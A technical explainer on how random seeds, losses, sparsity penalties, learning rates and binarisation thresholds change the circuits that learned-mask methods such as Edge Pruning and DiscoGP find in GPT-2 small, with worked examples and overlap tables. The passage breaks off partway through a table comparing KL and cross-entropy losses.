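# How random seeds and training settings change the circuits found by learned masks

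## Circuits, learned masks and how two circuits are compared

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that still produces a particular behaviour when the rest is switched off. Researchers study circuits in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. A researcher might trace one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, to a few hundred of a model's tens of thousands of connections. People first found circuits by hand, and since 2023 several programs have automated the search.

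One way to automate the search for a circuit is to train a mask. The program attaches a number to every connection in the model and adjusts those numbers by gradient descent until most are near 1 (keep the connection) or near 0 (remove it). The model's own weights stay fixed. Mask training starts from a random state, draws new random numbers at every step, and depends on chosen settings such as the learning rate, the loss and the penalty on circuit size. A second run with a different random seed or loss can produce a different circuit that does the task about as well. Researchers have reported pairs of circuits for the same task that overlap by around 70%, and pairs that overlap by 4% when deliberately made to differ.

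The model may have one circuit for the task, which the search measures noisily, or it may have many, with each run finding one of them. Experiments on this question depend on a few definitions, and the choice of definition changes the numerical results considerably.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. At 117 million parameters it is tiny by present standards, but it became the usual test model because so many earlier studies had analyzed it. It has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in the text to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each word position separately. The nodes of the graph are the heads, the MLPs, the input embedding and the final output.

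These components share a running total, the residual stream. The input embedding starts the total, and each component reads it, computes a result and adds that result back in. Component $i$ therefore receives

$$y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1},$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding and every other term is the output of one earlier component. Because this is a plain sum, one can pull it apart again and treat each term as a connection of its own. The edge from $j$ to $i$ is the term $y_j$ in the input of $i$. Removing it changes what $i$ receives from $j$, while every other component that reads $y_j$ still gets the original.

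An attention head reads the residual stream through three channels. The query and the key determine which words it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Circuit researchers usually count these channels separately, so an edge can run into a head's query but not its value.

With layers numbered from 0 to 11, the heads in layer $l$ can read from the embedding and from the 13 components in each earlier layer, so $1 + 13l$ sources feed each of the 12 heads through three channels. This gives 31,320 edges over all layers. The MLPs, which also read the heads of their own layer, add 1,014 edges and the output adds 157, for a total of 32,491. A circuit is a subset of these edges. A circuit with an edge density of 3% keeps about 975 of them, and its sparsity is 97%. Trying all $2^{32{,}491}$ subsets is impossible, so the search needs a shortcut such as a trained mask.

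### The IOI task, and what replaces a removed edge

The standard test behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), which Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Given "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers generate thousands of such prompts by filling templates with names. ABBA templates repeat the second name, as in the example above, and BABA templates repeat the first.

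"IOI" can refer to different datasets. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) trained on 200 prompts from a set with 30 templates. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the DiscoGP method, generated 1,280 prompts for each evaluation and used only BABA templates.

To test a candidate circuit, a researcher has to choose what replaces the signal from each removed edge. With interchange ablation, the researcher also runs the full model on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and uses the signal that the edge carried in that run. With zero ablation, the researcher sets the signal to zero.

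Bhaskar and colleagues prefer interchange ablation because it keeps the sums inside the model within their normal range, but Yu and colleagues object that it removes too little. They compared the signals on each edge before and after the swap and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 on IOI, where 1 means the same direction. Swapping in a completely different sentence gave 0.597. They also took an IOI circuit from ACDC, an earlier program that tests edges one at a time by interchange, and ran it with everything else set to zero. It scored 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

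The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two prompts are meant to differ only in the names, and the names may be encoded in the small part of the signal that changed. The accuracy figure is stronger evidence. Under interchange ablation, the removed edges still supply whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the sentence structure, so the circuit doesn't need to contain the edges that compute it. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to compute everything itself. In the DiscoGP line of work, a circuit that passes the zero-ablation test is called a sheaf.

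Papers differ in how they measure faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. Bhaskar and colleagues use KL divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree, taken over all possible next words. A circuit that could only guess between the two names would score about 0.69 on IOI. Yu and colleagues think this measure penalizes a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task, so they use accuracy instead. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also use accuracy and count an IOI answer as right when the correct name gets a higher probability than the other one, so guessing scores 50%.

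The DiscoGP papers also remove the circuit, keep all the remaining edges, and measure the accuracy of what is left. If this complement accuracy is near chance, they consider the circuit complete, meaning that it contains the parts of the model that the task depends on.

### One mask entry through a training step

Learned masks are older than circuit research. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017; published at ICLR 2018) devised the kind of mask described below in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, to shrink networks during training. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used it for interpretation. They masked the weights or neurons of the language model BERT and tested whether the remaining subnetwork could still tag parts of speech or parse a sentence. Their method, Subnetwork Probing, is still used, for instance in *Analyzing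 the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, applies the idea to edges instead of weights.

Edge Pruning gives each edge a trainable number, the logit, written $\log\alpha$. A high logit means that the edge will probably stay. The first source of randomness is the logit's initial value.

Each training step uses a batch of 32 prompts with their corrupted partners. The prompts are normally shuffled, which is a second source of randomness. The corrupted partners are a third, because researchers make them by swapping in the name from another example picked at random, although this can happen just once, when the dataset is built.

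Now the program needs a mask value for the edge. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\right),\qquad z=\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s-0.1)\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression $1.2\,s-0.1$ stretches that range so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the minimum and maximum clip off what sticks out. The resulting $z$ is the mask value, and the distribution it follows is the hard concrete distribution. For an edge whose logit is 1, three different draws give three quite different values:

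| Draw $u$ | Noise term | $s$ | After stretching | Mask value $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.46 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1 |

A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so without the stretching no edge would be fully removed. With it, any $s$ below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and any $s$ above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. At a logit of 1, about 11% of draws give exactly 1 and fewer than 1% give exactly 0.

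The noise also helps training, because the gradient is zero wherever a value is clipped. Without noise, an edge that had reached 0 would receive no gradient and could never return. Louizos and colleagues note that the random draws smooth this out on average. Even an edge whose typical value lies past the clipping point sometimes gets a value between 0 and 1, and on those steps it receives a gradient.

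If the draw is 0.5, the receiving component gets a blend of 78% clean signal and 22% corrupted signal. The program blends the signals for all the edges at once, runs the resulting model on the batch, and measures the KL divergence from the full model. It then adds a sparsity penalty, which depends on the gap between the current share of removed edges and a target that rises during training. The program uses the gradient of the sum to adjust every logit, then makes new draws for the next step. Edge Pruning also trains a mask for each node and multiplies it by the edge masks, so closing one node removes all its outgoing edges. Runs with edge masks alone had trouble becoming sparse.

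The update to one edge depends on the random numbers drawn for all the other edges on that step, because the program measured the loss with all of them in place. The GPT-2 runs took 3,000 steps, so at one draw per edge per step, each run used about 97 million random numbers. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly silences units, would have been another source of randomness, but Bhaskar and colleagues switched it off because it made the optimisation noisy.

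The last step, binarisation, turns the mask into a circuit. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise at this stage and compute $z$ from the logit alone. This gives 0.78 again for the example edge, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep it. Edge Pruning instead searches for the threshold at which the share of entries kept equals the average of all the mask values. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so whether an edge at 0.4 is kept can depend on the values of all the others.

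DiscoGP handles the in-between values differently. It draws two random numbers, $U_1$ and $U_2$, for each edge and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l-\log\dfrac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $l$ is again the trainable logit and $\tau$, the temperature, is a setting that controls how sharply $s$ moves towards 0 or 1. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid. Then it rounds straight away: the edge is fully present if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and fully absent otherwise. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method relies on a device called the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the rounded value, and the backward pass computes the gradient as if the model had used $s$ itself.

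The noise term in DiscoGP follows a logistic distribution, so an edge with logit $l$ is present on a fraction $\sigma(l)$ of the steps, whatever the temperature. At a logit of 1, the whole edge is present on about 73% of steps and absent on the rest, whereas Edge Pruning would use a partly open edge. Without the noise after training, the same threshold of 0.5 keeps only the edges with logits above zero.

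DiscoGP's loss has three parts. One rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and another pushes the complement towards a uniform guess. The third is the average of $\sigma(l)$ over all edges, which is simply the expected density, and computing it takes no random draw. The removed edges carry zeros. DiscoGP and Edge Pruning therefore differ in their noise, their loss and their ablation all at once, and a contrast between their results cannot by itself be put down to any one of these. (The original DiscoGP could also mask individual weights; Chen and colleagues use it on edges only.)

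Chen and colleagues name two sources of randomness in both methods, the initial logits and the noise drawn for every edge. In practice, one seed often sets both, along with the order of the data. When two seeds give different circuits, it is therefore unclear which of these caused the difference. To find out, one would have to vary only the noise while keeping the initial logits fixed, or the reverse.

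### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU, also known as the Jaccard index. Count the edges that circuits $A$ and $B$ share and divide by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no common edge score 0. But two circuits picked blindly would also share a few edges. Suppose each keeps every edge of the graph with probability $p$, independently. A given edge is then in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p-p^2$, so in a large graph the expected IoU is close to

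$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The overlap expected by chance is about 1.5% at a density of 3% and about 5.3% at a density of 10%. We can't conclude anything about the model from an observed overlap without comparing it to the chance value.

Even then, the comparison can overstate how similar two circuits are, because it assumes that every edge is equally likely to be picked. Suppose a search method picks edges from only one fifth of the graph. Two unrelated circuits with 3% density overall would each fill 15% of that fifth, and their expected IoU would be about 8%. So an overlap several times the chance level could mean that two circuits share a mechanism, or only that their edges are concentrated in the same region, such as the early layers. A stricter baseline would shuffle edges only within a layer.

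The sizes of the circuits matter as much as the IoU itself. Here are three invented pairs in GPT-2 small, all with an IoU of 10%:

| Edges in $A$ | Edges in $B$ | Shared | IoU | Containment | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 182 | 10% | 18% | 31 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 3 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,091 | 10% | 18% | 1,108 |

Containment is the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also lie in the larger one. The 100-edge circuit lies wholly inside its partner, which suggests that the two runs agreed and one pruned harder. Its IoU is still no higher than that of two 1,000-edge circuits that mostly disagree, because IoU can never exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger. The 6,000-edge circuits share over a thousand edges, but randomly chosen circuits of the same size would overlap just as much. Containment also has a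 chance level, equal to the density of the larger circuit, so a large enough circuit will contain most of any smaller one.

The two measures can give very different values for a real pair of circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model with 3.87 million edges, on a task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. They searched once with an instruction as the prompt and once with worked examples, and got circuits of 1,041 and 1,464 edges with 653 in common. They reported the overlap as 62.7% of the smaller circuit, while the IoU is about 35%. Both figures are far above chance, since random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average.

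IoU and containment count every edge equally, however much it affects accuracy. In the same pair, the 653 shared edges, run alone as a circuit with the instruction prompt, reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 79.25% for the whole 1,041-edge circuit. The other 388 edges, over a third of the circuit, added less than seven percentage points.

Measured overlap also depends on whether one compares edges or nodes, because two circuits can use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. Chen and colleagues found much higher overlap between nodes than between edges in their pairs of circuits, and attributed this partly to each circuit already including a large fraction of the nodes. The chance formula supports this explanation, since two circuits that each used a random 60% of the nodes would have an expected node IoU of about 43%.

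## What the penalty, learning rate, initialisation and threshold do to a mask

A small invented example shows how a mask can depend on its starting point and its settings, even with no random noise at all. Suppose that two edges carry the same signal and that the task needs one unit of it. Their mask values are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and training minimises

$$L=(1-z_1-z_2)^2+0.2\,(z_1+z_2).$$

The squared term grows as the circuit gets too little or too much of the signal, and the penalty adds 0.2 for each fully open edge. The loss depends only on the sum of the two mask values and is lowest when that sum is 0.9, so (0.9, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 0.9) are equally good.

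Gradient descent has to end up at one of these pairs. The slope of the loss is $-2(1-z_1-z_2)+0.2$ for both edges, so every step moves both values by the same amount, and the difference $z_1-z_2$ never changes. The starting point therefore determines the circuit:

| Start | End | Kept at threshold 0.5 | Kept at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2) | edge 1 | edge 1 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.7) | edge 2 | edge 2 |
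| (1, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) | neither | both |

All three runs finish with a training loss of 0.19. The circuits from the first two starts share no edges, and each has a loss of 0.2 after rounding. The mask from the even start has a much higher loss after rounding, 1 if neither edge stays and 1.4 if both do.

With a penalty weight of $\lambda$ instead of 0.2, the best sum is $1-\lambda/2$. A run that starts from (0.9, 0.4) with a weight of 0.6 ends at (0.6, 0.1), and a threshold of 0.5 still keeps edge 1. From the same start, this threshold keeps edge 1 for any weight below 1 and neither edge for any weight above 1. A run is more sensitive to the penalty when its two starting values are closer together. From (0.65, 0.6), training with no penalty ends at (0.525, 0.475) and keeps edge 1, but a weight of 0.2 is enough to lose both edges.

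The form of the penalty also affects whether a mask splits a signal between edges. Cao and colleagues penalise the probability that a mask entry is non-zero. Under that kind of penalty, splitting the signal over two edges incurs about twice the penalty of sending it through one, so the even split is no longer optimal. But the two edges are still interchangeable, so the penalty favours neither.

Random sampling changes the picture again. Suppose each edge is either fully present, with probability $p_1$ or $p_2$, or fully absent, as in DiscoGP. The average loss is then

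$$1-0.8\,(p_1+p_2)+2p_1p_2,$$

and its slope with respect to $p_1$ is $2p_2-0.8$. If edge 2 is present less than 40% of the time, training makes edge 1 more likely, and otherwise it makes edge 1 less likely. Any difference between the two edges now grows. The only stable end points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a perfectly even start would stall at (0.4, 0.4) until some noise tipped it one way or the other. Sampling gets rid of half-open edges, but it also lets a tiny early difference decide which edge survives.

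*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a mask-training method, Uniform Gradient Sampling, partly to avoid half-open edges. If each edge has an adjustable strength, training tends to get stuck at the best strengths instead of fully keeping or removing the edges. Uniform Gradient Sampling instead trains the probability that an edge is present. To estimate how much an edge matters, it sets the edge to a random strength between 0 and 1, samples the other edges, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to that strength. Averaged over all strengths, this gradient equals the loss with the edge fully open minus the loss with it fully closed. In the two-edge example, adding the penalty gives exactly the slope $2p_2-0.8$.

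### The penalty and the sparsity target

In Edge Pruning the user doesn't set the penalty weight directly. Bhaskar and colleagues add the term

$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

to the loss, where $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ is the target. The program also trains $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, by gradient ascent, so they grow when the mask falls short of the target. The target itself starts at 0 and rises in a straight line for most of the run.

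On GPT-2 small the researchers set the final value of the target $t$ as high as 1.1, which would mean removing 110% of the edges. They chose an unreachable target because runs usually settle slightly below the target. With $t$ at 1.1, the gap between the target and the actual sparsity is at least 0.1 however sparse the mask becomes, so both $\lambda$s keep growing until the run stops. The final pressure to remove an edge therefore depends on the number of steps and the learning rate of the $\lambda$s as well as on the target.

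The node masks have a separate target, which was 0.72 for IOI and slightly lower for the other two tasks, predicting a gendered pronoun and completing a year with a later one (Greater-Than). It is unclear how this target was used in the GPT-2 runs, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code. The method section applies the sparsity term only to edge masks, but the appendix lists node targets for the same runs and then describes a node term as a change made for CodeLlama-13B.

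This could matter a lot because node masks remove edges in blocks. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, and one in the last layer has two. If one run closes an early head that another run leaves open, that single mask entry rules out up to 409 edges for the first circuit and none for the second.

Other methods use a fixed penalty weight, which is easier to sweep. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, trained masks on whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons. They multiplied the task and faithfulness losses by $1-\lambda$ and the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$. Performance held up to a $\lambda$ of 0.975 on GPT-2 and about 0.85 on Llama-3.2-1B, then dropped sharply. At these limits, the ratio of the penalty's weight to that of the other losses, $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, is 39 for GPT-2 and about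 5.7 for Llama. A weight that works for one model can therefore be far too strong for another, though they found that the best value was fairly stable across tasks within a model.

Sweeping the penalty weight can also help a researcher choose a circuit's size. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) varied the weight to get masks with different numbers of heads, and chose about 10 components, the smallest number that scored well on both of its accuracy criteria. When the loss contained only one of those criteria, no penalty weight in the sweep produced a mask that scored well on both.

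Yu and colleagues varied the sparsity settings of DiscoGP on IOI. Accuracy stayed almost perfect until the circuit was down to about 1% of the edges and 15% of the nodes. So a wide range of penalties gives circuits with almost perfect accuracy, and accuracy is little help in choosing between them.

DiscoGP has another weight, $\lambda_c$, on the loss term that makes the complement fail. In the two-edge example, a circuit with only edge 1 leaves edge 2 in the complement, where it can still do the task. A large $\lambda_c$ would push training to keep both edges, so runs would no longer differ in which one they keep. By this reasoning, $\lambda_c$ could affect how much runs agree as well as how complete each circuit is.

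### Learning rate and length of training

Edge Pruning uses much higher learning rates than ordinary network training. With the noise switched off, a mask value is exactly 0 when its logit is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 when it is above about 2.4. Bhaskar and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that a parameter moves by about the learning rate at each step if successive gradients are similar. A logit can therefore move from −2.4 to 2.4 in about six steps at a learning rate of 0.8, but would need about 160 steps at 0.03.

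A few unusual batches could therefore close an edge at the higher learning rate, while at the lower rate each edge's value would reflect an average over many more batches. The edge can reopen, but by then the other edges may have adapted to its absence. This is an inference from how the optimiser works, and nobody seems to have tested it on a circuit.

The settings that Bhaskar and colleagues report vary widely:

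| Run | Steps (target rising) | Mask learning rate | Final edge target | Learning rate of the $\lambda$s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI with 30 templates | 3,000 (2,500) | 0.8 | up to 1.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI with one template | 3,000 (2,500) | 1 | up to 1.1 | 1 |
| Tracr, xproportion | 720 (640) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.0001 |
| Tracr, reverse | 6,000 (5,900) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.001 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 6,000 (5,500) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

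Tracr is a compiler that turns a known program into a small transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. The xproportion program computes what share of the symbols so far are x's, and reverse turns a list around. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. For reverse, Bhaskar and colleagues call the learning rate of the penalty "tricky" to set, because it was easy to regularise too little or too much. They solved this by lengthening the run to 6,000 steps, which let them combine a fairly high learning rate for the $\lambda$s with an aggressive target.

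With a Tracr model, a researcher can tell that a setting is wrong by comparing the resulting circuit with the right answer. GPT-2 has no such answer, so a poorly chosen setting just produces a circuit with a different size and KL divergence. Bhaskar and colleagues chose their node targets for GPT-2 from a few pilot runs and held them largely fixed for each task. They expect that a grid search would improve the results further.

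When to stop training is also a setting. Bhaskar and colleagues always use the mask from the last step, while Yu and colleagues save several masks during training and report the one with the highest validation accuracy. If several checkpoints score nearly the same, a few validation prompts could determine which circuit Yu and colleagues report.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applies DiscoGP to HuBERT, a model that encodes recorded speech. On a vowel task, the combined weight and edge masks scored 89.2% on the test set, compared with 84.9% for weight masks alone. On a consonant task, the combined masks did worse, scoring 79.4% against 83.4%. The paper suggests that the edge stage would benefit from early stopping, but it reports averages over three runs and doesn't show how the edges change during training.

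### Starting values, temperature and batches

Learning rate and starting value are hard to separate, because both affect how long it takes an edge to cross the threshold. *Self-Masking Networks for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2024), a paper about adapting networks to new data, works this out for a simpler mask. Each weight has a score, and the mask keeps the weight if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the score starts at $s_0$, the threshold is $\mu$, the learning rate is $\eta$, and $G$ is the sum of all the gradients so far. The mask drops the weight once

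$$s_0-\eta G<\mu,\qquad\text{or}\qquad G>\frac{s_0-\mu}{\eta}.$$

Only the ratio on the right matters. If scores start at 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 halves the ratio, and so does doubling the learning rate. In the paper's experiment, these two changes gave the same loss curve.

Even then, the paper warns against expecting exactly the same masks, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run and rounding errors depend on the scale of the numbers. A fixed seed doesn't control these effects. The equivalence also assumes that gradients are independent of the score, which isn't true of Edge Pruning or DiscoGP, where the slope of the sigmoid changes with the logit. The ratio is only a rough guide for these methods, but it still means that we can learn little from a learning rate without the starting value. Bhaskar and colleagues' list of settings doesn't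 include a starting value for the logits.

Two studies searched over starting values. *Break It Down* (2023), which looked for subnetworks that perform parts of a larger task in vision models and BERT, tried two learning rates (0.01 and 0.0001), four starting values from −0.05 to 0.1, and three choices of which layers to mask. This required 24 runs for each model and part-task, and all the runs together took about 2,450 GPU-hours. Among the subnetworks with at least 90% accuracy on their task, the study chose the one with the best performance score. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) ran a random search over three values each of the learning rate, penalty weight, starting value and $\beta_{max}$, the maximum steepness of the mask function. The search selected the same values for the echo, copy, repeat and reverse tasks, with a learning rate and penalty weight of 0.0001 and a starting value of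 0.05.

Both searches used one starting value for all mask entries in a run. This removes one source of randomness, but in the two-edge example, tiny differences matter most when both entries start equal. The sign of the starting value can also matter. If the final mask keeps only the entries above zero, it will keep an entry that gets almost no gradient if that entry starts at 0.05 and drop it if it starts at −0.05.

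The effect of temperature depends on the method. In DiscoGP it affects only the gradient, not how often an edge is present. The straight-through estimator uses the slope $s(1-s)/\tau$. At a low temperature this slope is close to zero for most draws and very large for the few where $s$ is near 0.5, so each update depends on fewer edges and is noisier.

In hard concrete masks, the temperature also changes the mask values themselves, and the same temperature can have very different effects in different methods. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, multiplies the noise by 2/3 and leaves the logit unchanged, while Haider and colleagues divide both the noise and the logit by 0.66. At a logit of 1, Haider and colleagues' formula gives a mask value of exactly 0 or 1 on about 43% of draws, compared with about 12% for Edge Pruning.

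Batch size determines how much the gradient varies from step to step. Edge Pruning used 32 prompts per batch on GPT-2 and just one on CodeLlama-13B, where memory was limited. The paper tested several training set sizes with the number of steps held fixed. At 96.6% sparsity on IOI, the KL divergence fell from 0.25 with 200 prompts to 0.22 with 400 and 0.20 with 100,000. With 200 prompts, training uses each one about 480 times. The modest improvement from adding more suggests that 200 prompts are nearly enough for faithfulness, although a mask trained on so few may still include edges that suit those particular prompts.

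### Turning the mask into a circuit

Edge Pruning's threshold depends on the average of all the mask values, including those of the nodes. In the two-edge example, (0.7, 0.2) has an average of 0.45, so the threshold should keep about 45% of the entries, or 0.9 of an edge. The closest possible result is to keep edge 1 alone, which any threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 does. For (0.45, 0.45) the rule fails, because any threshold keeps both edges or neither. Exact ties are unlikely in a real mask with tens of thousands of entries, though near-ties may well occur. The user can also choose another threshold to get an exact sparsity.

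Haider and colleagues use a fixed rule that keeps an entry if

$$\log\alpha>\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta},$$

where $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$ are the ends of the stretched range. Put into their mask formula with the noise removed, this condition means that the mask value is above zero. An entry at 0.05 therefore stays, although a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. Applied to the two-edge example, the rule keeps both edges from all three starting points. The runs now agree perfectly, but only because the rule no longer separates an edge at 0.7 from one at 0.2. When two methods differ in how consistent their circuits are, the threshold is one possible reason.

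Each rounding decision matters more when the masks are on nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper that introduced ACDC, compared that method with a modified version of Subnetwork Probing. This version had no probe (a small classifier trained on the model's output), used ACDC's objective, and blended in corrupted signals instead of scaling a node's output towards zero. The resulting circuit included every edge between two unmasked nodes, so one node near the threshold can add or remove dozens of edges.

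Some methods clean up the circuit after rounding. Yu and colleagues, for example, remove any edge that cannot be reached from the input or the output. If the mask value of one edge in a chain falls just below the threshold, this clean-up can delete the rest of the chain, so a small difference between two masks can become a larger difference between their circuits.

### What the sweeps measured

The published sweeps mostly report how good the circuits are, and say little about whether they consist of the same edges:

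| Source | What varied | What the source reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | edge target, number of prompts | KL divergence, task performance, running time |
| Yu and colleagues | sparsity settings | accuracy, number of nodes and edges |
| Haider and colleagues | penalty weight | accuracy, KL divergence, share of parameters removed |
| *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* | penalty weight | two accuracies, number of components |
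| *Break It Down* | learning rate, starting value, masked layers | settings of the best run |
| *Self-Masking Networks for Unsupervised Adaptation* | learning rate, threshold | loss curves |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) | how edges are scored, with no trained mask | overlap between circuits |

The 2024 DiscoGP preprint has no sweep of learning rate, initial logit, temperature or batch size. There also seems to be no published experiment, for Edge Pruning or DiscoGP, that changes one of these four settings and compares the edges that remain. (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, find edge circuits in vision transformers, but their program removes edges one at a time, as ACDC does, so it has no mask to train and none of these settings.)

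Accuracy can't replace a direct comparison of the circuits. In their work on speech models, Wei and colleagues saved memory by using a version of DiscoGP in which attention heads can read only from the current layer and the one before. They say that this doesn't change the circuits it discovers, but their evidence is limited to accuracies and densities. The restricted search can't return a circuit in which a head reads from any layer further back. Accuracy also changed, falling from 79.4% to 71.3% on HuBERT's consonant task and rising from 81.2% to 83.6% for another speech model, Wav2Vec 2.0.

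The last source in the table did compare edges, using EAP-IG, a method that scores each edge's importance with gradients and keeps the highest-scoring edges. On Greater-Than in a Llama model, combining scores across prompts by median instead of sum, while also changing what replaces a removed signal, lowered the IoU with the median circuit to 0.086. On IOI, two variants of the method had an IoU of 0.071. Random circuits would have an IoU of 0.086 if each kept about 16% of the edges, so whether these figures are above chance depends on the size of the circuits. Settings can therefore change most of the edges in a circuit. The size of the effect may differ for learned masks, because EAP-IG scores each edge separately, while a mask trains all of them together.

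A similar test for trained masks would have to allow for the seed. Bhaskar and colleagues' GPT-2 circuits have IoUs of about 0.5 to 0.7 when only the seed differs, so an IoU of 0.6 between a run at a learning rate of 0.8 and another at 0.4 would not show that the learning rate matters. Five seeds at each rate would give 20 pairs of runs with the same learning rate and 25 pairs with different ones. If the pairs with different rates overlapped clearly less, the learning rate would be changing the edges more than the seed alone does. *Break It Down* trained 24 masks for each part-task to choose one, so this comparison might need little more than keeping the masks that a search normally discards.

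## Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small: twelve seeds, then a different loss

Changing only the seed replaces between a fifth and a third of the edges in a typical Edge Pruning circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method with 12 different seeds on each of three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and Gendered Pronoun. They describe the runs as different random initialisations of the mask, but the seed probably also set the sampling noise and the prompt order.

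The runs hardly differed in sparsity or KL divergence, and the paper calls both "remarkably consistent". The edges varied more. Twelve circuits make 66 pairs, and the IoU of most pairs was between 0.5 and 0.7. Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges, which is 67% at an IoU of 0.5 and 82% at 0.7. The table converts this into approximate edge counts:

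| Task | Target sparsity | Edges per circuit | IoU expected by chance | Shared at IoU 0.5–0.7 | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 97.5% | 812 | 1.3% | 540–670 | 20 |
| Greater-Than | 99.0% | 325 | 0.5% | 220–270 | 3 |
| Gendered Pronoun | 97.0% | 975 | 1.5% | 650–800 | 29 |

The overlap is far above chance on every task. Even if Edge Pruning picked edges from only one fifth of the graph, two unrelated IOI circuits would have an IoU of about 7%. Still, two typical IOI runs each keep roughly 140 to 270 edges that the other removes, and their outputs are about equally close to the full model's.

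### Vital and redundant edges

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant, and leave open how to define a circuit in that case. Their IoUs are consistent with this suggestion, but also with a model that has no vital edges.

A pairwise IoU of about 0.5 doesn't determine how many edges all 12 IOI circuits share. If every run kept the same 541 edges and drew its other 271 from a very large pool, any two circuits would have an IoU of about 0.5, and all 12 would share the 541 edges. If each run instead kept each of 1,218 useful edges independently with probability 2/3, the average circuit size and pairwise IoU would be about the same. But each edge would appear in all 12 circuits with probability $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%, so the circuits would share only about 9 edges. Counting how many of the 12 circuits contain each edge would distinguish these cases,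 but the paper reports only the pairwise values.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some support to the authors' interpretation. They took one circuit for each of four tasks and removed its edges one at a time, both from the circuit and from the full model. Edges that mattered a lot to the full model also mattered a lot to the circuit. Removing other edges made no difference to the full model but slightly changed the circuit's output. One explanation the authors give is that the full model has backup components that the circuit lacks. One would expect this result if two edges carry the same signal and the mask has kept only one. Connecting this to the seeds would require checking whether the edges that vary between runs are the ones that can be removed from the full model without effect.

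Some of the varying edges may also do very little. The sparsity target largely fixes the size of the circuit, so if 600 edges were enough for IOI, a run could choose the other 200 almost arbitrarily. In that case, pruning harder should remove the extra edges and make the circuits more similar.

### Replacing KL divergence with cross-entropy

In 2026, Chen and colleagues repeated the seed experiment with two losses. They trained one set of Edge Pruning masks with the original KL divergence and another with a cross-entropy loss that compares only the right answer with a wrong one. They used IOI and Docstring, a task in which the model completes a Python function's documentation with the next parameter's name.

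| Task | Loss | Lowest IoU | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Mean edges per circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 498.5 | 96.95% |
| IOI | cross-entropy | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 319.8 | 98.65% |
| Docstring | KL | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,427.5 | 88.25% |
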